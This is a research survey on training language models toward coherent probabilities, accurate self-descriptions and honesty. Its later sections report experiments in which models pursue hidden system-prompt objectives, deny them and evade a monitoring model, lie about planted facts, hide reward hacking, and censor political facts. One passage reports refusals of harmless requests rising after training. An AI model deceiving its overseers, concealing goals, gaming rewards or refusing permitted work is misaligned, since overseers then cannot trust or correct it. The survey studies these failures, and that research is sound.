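A model that gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow should give a 40% chance of no rain. These are different questions, so training a model to give the same answer to reworded versions of one question doesn't cover this case. A model's statements about itself can also contradict its behavior, as when it says it refuses to write insults and then writes one on request. Researchers have tried to train models to avoid both kinds of inconsistency.

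### Dutch books

Treating probabilities as prices is a simple way to test whether they are coherent. A ticket pays $1 if an event happens, and the model must buy or sell it at the probability it stated. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain. A bettor sells it both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents whether or not it rains. If the two probabilities had summed to 90%, the bettor would have bought both tickets for 90 cents and collected $1.

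A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book. Probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that this is the case exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. Like other tests of coherence, this one doesn't require knowing whether it rained, and probabilities that pass it can still be inaccurate.

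Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the test to fifteen models' forecasts of stock returns. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns, divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, and asked for the probability of every combination of ranges. This took 14 questions, each asked in a separate conversation. They measured incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per $1 ticket traded, which equals the smallest margin by which the stated probabilities would have to change to become coherent. In the rain example, the profit is 10 cents on two tickets, or 0.05 per ticket, and lowering each probability by 5 points, to 55% and 45%, would remove it.

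The forecasts' average distance from coherence ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199, or about 20 percentage points, for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar then looked for what makes GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent. Incoherence rose when the questions linked two stocks or two days, even when the number of questions stayed the same. It also rose when the prompt included a relevant news headline about the company or an irrelevant remark, such as a note that the requester's phone battery was at 70%. Some irrelevant remarks raised incoherence about tenfold.

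Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the answers were identical across five repetitions. But asking all 14 questions in one prompt instead of in separate conversations nearly eliminated it, so the model can evidently produce coherent probabilities when the questions appear together.

### Training away the bettor's profit

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a reason why better prediction of text wouldn't remove this kind of incoherence. Suppose half the writers in a training set assert a claim and half deny it. Suppose also that 80% of those who assert it write formally and 80% of those who deny it write casually. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim an 80% chance in a formal conversation and a 20% chance in a casual one. Both numbers are correct predictions of what the writer will say. But a user's choice of style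 is no evidence about the claim, and a bettor who buys a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 20 cents and sells it for 80 makes 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More text of this kind wouldn't help, because the training objective never compares the two answers.

One possible remedy is to add text that spells out how claims relate to each other. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) describes a method meant to make the statements a model treats as likely compatible, and to make the model treat whatever they imply as likely too. The model itself writes out what each starting document implies or contradicts. Given the false statement that country music originated in the United Kingdom, for instance, it infers that the UK is famous for country music. Lampinen and colleagues later proposed a similar remedy for the reversal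 curse.

Dragonevskiy instead made the bettor's profit part of the penalty when training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on true-or-false questions about facts. The penalty covered bets on a statement and its negation, and on the same statement in two question formats. In a first experiment, the guaranteed profit on negations fell almost to zero, including on new statements. But in two of the four runs, the model became coherent in a useless way and could no longer answer simple reasoning questions better than chance. A model can deny the bettor a guaranteed profit by assigning 50% to every statement, or by giving extreme answers that agree with each other but have nothing to do with the truth.

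Adding a Brier penalty on statements whose truth value was known mostly fixed this problem, and eight of ten runs avoided it. The table shows averages across runs, where lower profits mean more coherence.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on facts only | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
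| Profit on transitivity (no penalty in training) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

Transitivity is the rule that if Anna is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl, then Anna is older than Carl. No bet in training used this rule, yet coherence on it improved in all ten runs. The training therefore transferred to another logical relation, but the effect was small because the original model was already almost coherent there. Most of the benefit came from preventing the damage that training on facts alone caused. In the first experiment, coherence on another untrained relation, conjunction ("A and B"), did not change beyond noise.

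A follow-up separated the two penalties. The Brier penalty alone reduced the profit on negations to 0.118 but did not improve agreement across formats, so the improvement in agreement came from the betting penalty.

Training was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters, and in one of four runs the model lost much of its accuracy on facts. The measure of coherence also has a weakness, because a model can score well by answering almost everything with near-total confidence. This was largely why the larger model was already nearly coherent within a single format before any of this training.

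### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

Coherent beliefs should also change by the right amount when evidence arrives. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of each hypothesis is its old probability times the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, rescaled so that the new probabilities sum to 1. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn to update this way by imitation.

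In their task, an assistant recommends flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, the assistant sees three flights with different departure times, durations, numbers of stops and prices, recommends one, and then learns which one the user chose. The user never states any preferences. The 624 possible users differ in whether they care about each feature and how strongly they prefer high or low values of it. After each round, the researchers measured how often the assistant picked the user's favorite in 100 new sets of three flights, where guessing would give 33%.

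With only 624 possible users, a program called the Bayesian Assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by treating all of them as equally likely. If the user picks a $750 direct flight over a $100 one with two stops, the program shifts probability toward users whose preferences fit that choice. Its recommendations are right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, the highest accuracy any assistant could expect from the same information.

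Most of the language models learned little from the user's choices. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds. The best of the eight models, Llama 3 70B, improved from 45% to 58%. Human volunteers in the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on recorded conversations, using two teachers. One was an oracle that knows the user's preferences and always recommends the right flight. The other was the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. Its recommendations may still be better training material, because they always follow from what the user has done so far, and a model can learn that connection. In the first round, the conversation contains nothing from which a model could infer the oracle's answer, so the example doesn't show how to find the right flight.

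With unlimited examples, the two teachers should in principle produce much the same model, because the best way to predict the oracle's answers is to do the Bayesian calculation. With only ten conversations per user, training on the Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses worked better than training on the oracle's answers. The table shows accuracy after the last round. The models were trained only on flights.

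| Test | Model | Untrained | Oracle teacher | Bayesian teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
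| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with features such as distance and rating. Web shopping differs more. It uses real products with long descriptions, and users have goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt in size XL. There are too many possible preferences, and they are too hard to specify, for an exact Bayesian calculation, so it is useful that a model can learn the skill on a simple task and apply it here. The advantage of the Bayesian teacher was smaller on web shopping, only 3 points for Qwen, and models trained directly on shopping did better still.

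In another test, the researchers asked the models to rate the user's preference for each flight feature from 1 to 5, then computed recommendations from the ratings. The models had trained on recommending flights, not on rating preferences, but the computed recommendations were still much more accurate after Bayesian teaching than before, and more accurate than after oracle teaching. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on one way of expressing confidence mostly failed to improve another.

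With 500 real people as users, only the trained models improved from round to round. But the untrained models started well, probably because people's tastes are predictable and many prefer cheap flights. Models trained with Bayesian teaching clearly beat the untrained ones only in some model families.

In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary for Google Research, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) describe the trained models as capable of cross-domain reasoning. This is fair for the subject matter but overstates the range of tasks. In every test, a user repeatedly picks from a short list and the model has to work out what the user likes. The study did not test whether the models would revise a diagnosis correctly after a lab result, or whether their probabilities for related events would avoid a Dutch book. So the models have shown skill at one family of tasks, and that skill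 extends to new subjects and at least one new answer format. It may be part of a more general ability to update beliefs, but showing this would require a test in which the model learns about something other than a user's tastes.

### Rewarding self-descriptions that match behavior

The paper that proposed self-consistency training suggested, as one variant, comparing a model's descriptions of itself with its behavior. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, turned this into a training method:

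1. In one conversation, ask the model how it handles some kind of request. In another, give it a request of that kind.
2. Sample the description and the response separately, so that the model can't read one off the other.
3. Score how well the description predicts the response.
4. Use reinforcement learning to update the descriptions, the responses or both.

Updating the model's descriptions of itself should make them more accurate while leaving its behavior roughly the same. Updating its responses instead should change its behavior to match the descriptions, even if they were wrong before.

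The first experiment used coins because a coin's bias can be described exactly. The model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with a chance of heads between 10% and 90%. It trained on sequences of flips for all 100, but on the correct chance of heads for only 50. Pres and colleagues then applied Self-CTRL to 40 of the other 50, rewarding the model for stating a chance of heads that made its own flips likely. Suppose it produces 7 heads and 3 tails. Stating 0.7 earns 7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3 = −6.1, while stating 0.5 earns −6.9, so the more accurate report scores higher. This training targeted only the descriptions. If it had rewarded changes in the flips too, the model could have scored better by making every coin land heads.

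The last ten coins tested whether the training carried over to new coins. R² measures how well the stated chances match the model's own flips. It is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they do no better than giving every coin the average. On these ten coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the correct chances for all 90 other coins reached 0.62, so rewarding agreement worked about as well as supplying the answers. However, ten coins is a small sample, and they test only new examples of the same task.

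### Refusals and the two held-out categories

In the second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B described in a few sentences how it handles ten categories of sensitive request, including what it will and won't write and under which conditions. A jury of language models, each following a different ethical theory, scored whether its responses complied with its description. The mix of theories was meant to discourage vague rules, since jurors who would all read a specific rule the same way might disagree about whether a response was "respectful".

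To test whether the descriptions had become more informative, the researchers had one of Google's Gemini models read them and write new requests that the model being tested should refuse or answer if its description was true. Before training, the tested model refused 36% of the requests that its description implied it would refuse. After training on descriptions, it refused 92%, and it still answered 99% of the requests it was supposed to answer.

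A separate run that trained the responses instead reduced failures on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless everyday requests from 1% to 10%. The resulting model refused only 62% of the requests that the auditor expected it to refuse, so no single model had the best result on both the auditor's test and HarmBench. Training descriptions and responses together came fairly close, with 91% on the auditor's test and 3.5% failures on HarmBench. A control run that judged responses without reference to any description did slightly better on the auditor's test than the run that trained responses to match descriptions. Rewarding agreement may therefore have added little to a general reward for good responses, at least on that test.

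The most direct test of a general disposition used two categories, hate speech and vulnerable audiences. Pres and colleagues trained the model neither on requests in these categories nor on questions about how it handles such requests. The jury nevertheless found that the model's self-descriptions and responses agreed better in these categories after training, whether the training had updated the descriptions, the responses or both. Learning only a separate rule for each of the eight training categories would not explain this improvement.

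But this is transfer only to new, fairly similar subject matter. The questions about the new categories used the same template, and the requests still tested when to refuse. A model might have improved in all ten categories by describing its refusals more specifically or refusing more readily, without any general tendency for its self-descriptions to match its behavior. The same jury supplied the training reward and measured the gain, so the model may partly have learned to give answers the jury scores highly. A stronger test would use questions about another kind of behavior, such as whether the model gives in when a user asks "Are you sure?"

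It was also hard to keep the agreement meaningful, because models often drifted toward saying they follow the principle "be safe" in all situations, which is too vague to predict anything. The researchers needed structured questions and extra rewards to prevent this. The method also needs examples of behavior on both sides of a rule, but Qwen3-8B complied with nearly everything, so it had too few refusals to learn from. The researchers present Self-CTRL as a targeted tool and do not claim it could make a model consistent in every domain.

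### Where introspection training stopped

Earlier studies trained models directly on facts about their own behavior. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict a property of the answer they would give to a prompt, such as its second character, without first writing the answer. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted properties of its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama, was correct about Llama's answers 31.8% of the time. This suggests that Llama was using information about itself that the training examples didn't contain.

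The new datasets covered the same properties as the training data, and the skill didn't extend much further. The models could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write, better than by guessing the most common answer. They showed no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. Llama learned to predict with 74.5% accuracy whether it would switch its answer after "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted Llama's switches slightly better, at 76.5%.

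Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found wider transfer within one kind of decision. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on example choices to give it random preferences, such as how much ceiling height matters to Macbeth when he buys a condo. They then trained it to report how much weight it gave each feature in some of these choices. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for fine-tuned preferences it had not been trained to report, and from 0.46 to 0.71 for preferences that had not been fine-tuned into it. Every test was a choice between two options with listed features, so the results don't show whether the model could report on anything else.

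The length of training may also matter. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that a model learned to describe its decisions accurately long after it had learned to make them. Its self-descriptions then improved sharply, with some transfer between tasks. A short training run could therefore end before this ability appears.

A model can describe itself accurately without introspecting. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well. The source of a description matters for auditing, because a model that relies on cues in the question is likely to describe itself wrongly where those cues are missing.

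The clearest failure to transfer is from predicting single answers to describing general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four newer models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its answers to single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But when they asked it about tendencies, such as how often it abandons a correct answer under pressure in different subjects, the correlation between its descriptions and its behavior barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. They tentatively suggest that a model can work out its answer to a prompt while reading it, but that no single computation contains a tendency across many prompts. Training directly on tendencies helped in some cases but didn't generalize broadly. It also changed the models' behavior, so a description could be out of date as soon as the model had learned it.

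Blandfort and Pawar also found that, before any such training, models' descriptions of themselves were no more accurate than their descriptions of AI assistants in general. In a related test of Self-CTRL, the auditor predicted the model's behavior on 400 borderline requests with and without reading the model's description of itself. The descriptions made the predictions slightly worse before training, but removed 81% of the auditor's errors after training on descriptions. The trained descriptions must therefore have contained more than the auditor already assumed about AI models. Self-CTRL trained on descriptions of tendencies from the start, which may be why it succeeded here.

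Self-description has transferred most widely so far when training varied the model as well as the question. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a different planted behavior, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small add-on, an adapter, that makes any of these copies describe its own behavior. The adapter also worked on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that had been trained by other methods to have hidden behaviors and not to disclose them. An investigating agent identified the hidden behavior 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. On a model with 52 planted habits that all served one hidden goal, the adapter revealed 16 of the habits but never the goal.

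In experiments with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, training the adapter on more categories of planted behavior raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, after which the rate leveled off. On new behaviors from the training categories, the rate kept rising, to 64.4% with seven. The adapter also produced many false alarms, in which a model described behaviors that it didn't have but that had been common in the adapter's training.

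## Training models to admit false statements

A model can give a false account of itself even when it has the relevant information. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a secret task in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions for a conversation, and told it to keep the task confidential. When they later asked whether it had a secret objective, it said no, although the instructions were still in the text it was processing. The model needed training to admit the task, since it already had the information and better introspection would not have changed its answer.

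### Confessing to wrong answers

Li and colleagues' method, self-report fine-tuning, uses conversations with two exchanges. In the first, the user asks a high-school factual question and the model answers, falsely in half the conversations. For example, the model answers a question about the term for cell death through injury or disease with "necrosis" in one conversation and, incorrectly, with "apoptosis" in another. In the second exchange, the user asks whether the previous answer was true, and the model replies truthfully, saying yes after "necrosis" and no after "apoptosis".

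Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on only 770 of these conversations, two for each of 385 questions. They trained it on both of its replies in each conversation, so it learned to give false answers as well as to admit them. Training on false answers is an odd way to teach honesty, and it had a drawback, but the method worked much less well without it. On new questions of the same kind, the trained model answered falsely 39% of the time and reported correctly on its answers 96% of the time.

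### From trivia to hidden objectives

In the main test, GPT-4.1 carried out four long tasks instead of these short conversations. Each task had an open objective from the user and a hidden one in the system prompt, which also told the model to keep the hidden objective secret. While planning a trip with email and booking tools, it had to book only American Airlines flights, which cost far more, or keep sharing someone's location with an outside address. While acting as a tutor, it had to obtain the user's email address or give the user a suspicious link. Li and colleagues also ran each task with no hidden objective, as a control.

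They then asked the model to choose between two statements, one saying that it was trying to complete a secret objective and one saying that it was not. They scored the answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of admissions that are true, and recall is the share of conversations with a hidden objective in which the model admits to it. A model that always denied having a hidden objective would have an F1 of 0. Half of the conversations had a hidden objective, so a model that always admitted to one would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

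The test was a new task that put GPT-4.1 under pressure to be dishonest, and the training had included nothing about secret objectives or instructions to conceal them. The model scored 0 before training and 0.98 after it, with false confessions in at most 1% of the control conversations.

The team tried eight questions, two on each of four topics. The table gives both F1 scores for each topic. In the last column, the original GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks and the trained copy only answered the questions afterward.

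| Topic of the questions | GPT-4.1 | Trained model | Trained copy as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objectives | 0.00, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.90, 0.93 |
| Honesty and transparency | 0.03, 0.13 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.86, 0.81 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.13, 0.02 | 0.89, 0.81 | 0.87, 0.70 |
| Harm | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.55 | 0.22, 0.51 |

The scores on harm are lower than the model would have earned by always confessing. Li and colleagues point out that some objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, weren't obviously harmful. They also suspect that earlier training made models especially reluctant to call themselves harmful.

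Getting the model to state the objective was harder. The team divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least half of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. Interrogations worked best when they opened with the choice between two statements, and opening with more open-ended questions led to more denials.

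Li and colleagues also gave the model a decoy, an innocent second objective that it could mention if it let slip that it had one. On three of the four tasks, the decoy did not change how much the trained model revealed.

### What the confessions might reflect

The trained model could be confessing because it has become less obedient to system prompts in general. Developers train models to follow the system prompt when a user's request conflicts with it, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. Here the system prompt ordered the model not to reveal its objective, so the model could confess only by disobeying. Li and colleagues therefore tested obedience on 247 unrelated conflicts, as when the system prompt forbids personal opinions and the user asks for one. GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt in 72% of these cases, and the trained model in 61%.

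Some confessions may therefore come from weaker obedience rather than greater honesty. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause, and another of their experiments supports them. They reversed the second reply in 10% of the training conversations, so that the model sometimes called a false answer true or a true answer false. They left the first replies, which had caused the loss of obedience, unchanged. Confessions about hidden objectives still became less reliable, so the accuracy of the training confessions must also matter. A cleaner test would use a model that can confess without disobeying anyone.

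Another limitation is that the hidden objective was always in the prompt. The trained model reported what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded, which suggests that it was repeating its instructions more than reflecting on what it had done. A model that acquired an objective in training could not read it from the prompt and might not be able to put it into words.

The training made the model more honest about its wrongdoing but did not reduce it. The model completed the hidden objectives about as often as before and was mostly just as good at evading a monitoring model.

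### A suite of dishonest models

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tried honesty training on a wider range of dishonest models in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (November 2025). According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the suite has 32 model organisms. Some had learned during training to lie about particular facts, so they did not need a prompt instructing them to lie.

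The team compared several ways of getting such models to tell the truth. Some changed only the text, for instance by having the model write as an author who explains what the assistant character is doing. Another was activation steering, similar to the intervention Kumaran and colleagues used to change how often Gemma abstained. The team took two responses to a system prompt that ordered deception, one admitting the deception and the other denying it, and added the difference between their activations to the model's activations.

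A third approach was fine-tuning on honest responses. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026), which later reused this data, describes its two formats. In one, the system prompt contains an instruction to deceive users, such as by telling drivers that grinding brakes are normal wear. When the user asks whether the model has any deceptive goals, it discloses them. In the other, the model gives the deceptive advice, the user asks whether that was honest, and the model admits that it wasn't. Unlike Li and colleagues, the Anthropic team trained the model only on the final, honest reply.

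Training on self-reports of this kind raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings not used in the training. In three of these, the models had first been trained to lie about one thing, and they lied less about it after being trained to be honest about other things. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, an outside summary of the study, reports that generic honesty fine-tuning reached 65%, apparently with a different version of the training. It also reports that the models could recognize their own lies fairly well when asked to classify them separately, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88.

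At an average rate of 52%, the models are still dishonest about half the time. But the direction of the result is relevant to whether honesty can be trained as a general disposition, because the training included nothing about the facts the models had learned to lie about.

### Whether the liars were still lying

Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, found a problem with one kind of model in the Anthropic suite, which obeys encoded instructions in the prompt, such as an order to answer in Polish, and denies doing so. They trained their own version from Llama 3.3 70B. It followed the hidden instruction 81% of the time and admitted to it less than 1% of the time.

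After self-report fine-tuning, the model admitted to following a hidden instruction on 59% of the prompts that had one. Most of these admissions were false, because the model now followed the instruction only 8% of the time. It also confessed on 28% of prompts that had no hidden instruction. Training on the Anthropic team's data had much the same effect. The model followed the hidden instruction 13% of the time and falsely confessed on 52% of prompts without one.

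Most of these confessions were therefore false. The model often just repeated phrases from its training. For example, it admitted that its last answer was untrue when asked about secret instructions.

Honesty training as such was probably not the cause, since fine-tuning on 500 examples from Alpaca, a standard set of ordinary requests and responses, also cut the rate at which the model followed the hidden instruction from 82% to 8%. A simpler planted rule was just as fragile. Basani and colleagues taught a model never to use the word "smile", but after training on 4,000 ordinary examples it used the word on 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it. A planted false belief about the singer Ed Sheeran lasted somewhat better but still fell from 77% to 29%.

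Some of the Anthropic team's gain in honesty may therefore come from forgetting, since a model that has forgotten its secret can't lie about it. This could affect only the settings that used models trained to lie, and Basani and colleagues rebuilt only some of the models. They can't say how large the effect was because the original study didn't report how often the models still followed their hidden instructions after training.

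There is also some doubt about whether models trained to say false things are lying. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveys seven families of these models, known as model organisms, and finds only limited evidence, for most of them, that the models believed otherwise. Training that changes what such a model says may therefore have corrected a belief or removed a reflex, which is not quite the same as making the model honest.

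Li and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4.1 avoid both problems. The model's objective was in the prompt, so fine-tuning couldn't erase it, and the model kept pursuing it.

### A separate honest channel

In a more ambitious experiment, the Anthropic team tried to create a specially marked block of output that would stay honest even when the assistant lied elsewhere. The idea came from reasoning models, which sometimes state in their written reasoning that they are going to cheat on a task and then hide this in their answer, apparently because training puts different pressures on the two kinds of text. A block that was never under pressure to deceive might likewise stay honest.

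For this to work, the model would need to draw on all of the assistant's knowledge when writing in the block, but not on its tendency to lie. The researchers tried to make the model treat the block differently from the assistant's replies by training it to write there in a style quite unlike an assistant's. They also trained the assistant to lie in reply to the same questions that the model had to answer honestly in the block.

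None of this worked better than training the assistant to be more honest and then asking it to use the block, without training it on the block. Inside the block, the model lied about the same information it had learned to lie about as an assistant, even though every example of the block it had seen was honest and the researchers had tried hard to separate the block from the assistant. It appears that training honesty only in one marked part of the output taught a specific behavior, while general honesty training had wider effects.

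OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. Dietz (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, added a second, honest persona, with its own small set of weights, to review what the main model wrote. The persona's reviews were right 96% of the time on a Llama model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring and conceal that it was doing so.

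The method's success may depend little on the separate persona. In *Ablating Split Personality Training* (2026), a member of the same team removed parts of the method one at a time. Plain follow-up questions from the user worked as well as the persona, and training with them was two to three times faster. The model could also skip the written review without losing accuracy.

### Training on lies the model would have told

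Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic researchers, has proposed that honesty training spreads only if it includes situations in which the model would otherwise have lied. For example, training a model to say that elephants are larger than mice should have no effect on its honesty elsewhere, because the model would have given that honest answer anyway.

The main evidence is an ablation of self-report fine-tuning, a rerun with one part removed. Li and colleagues kept the same conversations but trained GPT-4.1 only on the second reply, so the model could still read the false answers but no longer learned to produce them. This model revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any of the four tasks, and on two of the tasks it became much worse at admitting that it had a hidden objective.

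The original model's behavior helps explain this. When GPT-4.1 was shown a right or wrong answer to one of these easy questions and asked whether it was true, it already replied correctly 99% of the time, so training on the second reply alone gave it practice at something it did almost perfectly. When Li and colleagues trained only on the first reply, accuracy on the second fell to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Learning to give false answers had also made the model less truthful about them. In the full method, the model therefore has that fault to unlearn.

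A further variant supports this account. Li and colleagues again trained the model only on the second reply, but in conversations that contained a false answer, they added a system prompt instructing the model to answer falsely. This made the false answer something the model might well have written itself, and some of the transfer returned.

They also tested whether a confession has to match the facts or the model's beliefs for the training to transfer to hidden objectives. To separate the two, they used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least seven times. In one version of the training, the model learned to disown its usual wrong answer and stand by the right one, which is accurate but contradicts what it seems to believe. Transfer mostly disappeared. In the other version, the model learned to stand by its wrong answer and disown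 the right one. This restored much, but not all, of the transfer, even though every follow-up reply was factually mistaken. The behavior that transferred was therefore closer to honesty, in the ordinary sense of saying what one believes, than to accuracy.

The system prompt used during training also mattered. One version told the model to acknowledge its mistakes on factual questions, as it did in the training examples. The model then revealed nothing about its hidden objectives on two of the four tasks. A broader prompt, which described an assistant that values honesty above everything else, increased the details revealed on two tasks. A plausible explanation is that the narrow prompt fully accounts for the confessions, so the model can learn to follow it without changing in any other way. The pattern isn't consistent, however, because a prompt telling the model to defend its mistakes also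 increased disclosure on one task.

Marks's condition seems right, but the evidence for it comes largely from experiments with one model. It is also awkward to apply, because developers have to find situations in which a model lies, and they may not have found the lies they most want to prevent. They can instead teach a model to give false answers, as Li and colleagues did, but the model may go on giving them.

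### Supplied errors and the model's own

Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) measured that loss of accuracy and tried to avoid it. The model from *Spilling the Beans* got 43% of their factual questions wrong, though the original GPT-4.1 had answered all of them correctly. *Spilling the Beans* had reported no significant loss on three hard tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge when the model reasoned step by step. The loss seems to be concentrated in short factual questions, which resemble those used in training, but assistants get many of these.

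The obvious remedy is to have the model admit mistakes that it makes anyway. Chaurasia and colleagues sampled ten answers from GPT-4.1 to each question in MMLU-Pro and kept the questions that it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They built two sets of conversations on these questions, identical except for the wrong answer. One set used a mistake from GPT-4.1's own samples, and the other used a supplied error, a wrong option that the model had never chosen.

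(The terms on-policy and off-policy are confusing here. Chaurasia and colleagues call the supplied errors off-policy because the original model never made them. Li and colleagues call their own false answers on-policy because the model learned to produce them during training.)

Training the model on its own errors protected its knowledge. On questions that the original model knew, the model trained on its own errors was wrong 11% of the time, compared with 9% for the original and 48% for the model trained on supplied errors.

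But most of the transfer was lost when the model was trained on its own errors instead of supplied ones. In one test, the researchers placed a right or wrong answer in the model's earlier turn, told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was truthful. The score was the rate of confession after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones, in percentage points, so a model that always or never confesses scores 0. The model trained on supplied errors scored 48, while the one trained on its own errors scored 5, the same as the original model.

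Training a model on its own errors had some benefit. With no instruction to conceal anything, all three models confessed reliably. When the prompt told them to defend their answers, the original model stopped confessing reliably but both trained models continued. The two trained models differed only under the strongest instruction, which was to argue for the answer and hide the mistake. The gap between them was wider on the tutoring tasks with a hidden objective. The model trained on supplied errors admitted to having an objective almost every time, and it was the only model that reliably revealed the objective when asked open questions.

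Marks's condition would predict this. When a model gives a wrong answer of its own, it is usually just mistaken, so it is being honest when it then says the answer is true. Training it to say otherwise corrects a factual error. Training on supplied errors, however, teaches the model to say something it has reason to think false, which is much closer to lying.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested a version of this explanation. If training on a model's own mistakes works poorly because the model believes them, weakly held mistakes should work better than strongly held ones. They built two training sets of equal difficulty, one with wrong answers that the model gave occasionally (average belief 0.13) and one with its most firmly held mistakes (0.65). The two trained models were about equally good at admitting hidden objectives, and both were far worse than the model trained on supplied errors.

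This result counts against any simple link between the strength of a belief and the amount of transfer, and it fits poorly with Li and colleagues' finding that confessions should match belief. It isn't conclusive, because the test was small and a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives may still be very different from one it never gives. Chaurasia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a belief of exactly zero from the effect of someone else supplying the answer.

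Their second explanation was that training on its own errors had taught the model to say no by reflex whenever it sees one of its own answers. Such a model should reject its own wrong answers but not others. They tested both kinds of wrong answer on this model and on the one trained on supplied errors. Both models rejected 89% of the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gives. They rejected fewer of GPT-4.1's own wrong answers, 47% for the model trained on its own errors and 27% for the model trained on supplied ones.

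So one model disowned its mistakes more readily, but its honesty transferred less. The reflex can't be the whole explanation, since this model also rejected nearly all unfamiliar wrong answers. Chaurasia and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models carry over a habit of reporting in line with their own beliefs, rather than the act of confessing. They couldn't check this by examining GPT-4.1's internals, because its weights aren't public.

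All of these results come from that one model, mostly with a single training run for each version, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. If the results hold up, developers must choose between honesty that generalizes and factual reliability. They could avoid this choice by letting the original model do the tasks and using the model trained on false answers as a separate auditor. This lowered the scores only slightly on most questions (see the last column of the earlier table). But the auditor was worse at drawing out the content of a hidden objective on one of the four tasks, and decoys were more likely to mislead it.

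### Models that learned to censor

In all of these experiments, researchers created the dishonesty by training or by instruction. Casademunt and colleagues studied dishonesty that was not created for research, in Chinese open models that avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. Two Qwen3 models often refused to answer or gave false answers when asked about Falun Gong, the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. They occasionally answered correctly, so they had the knowledge.

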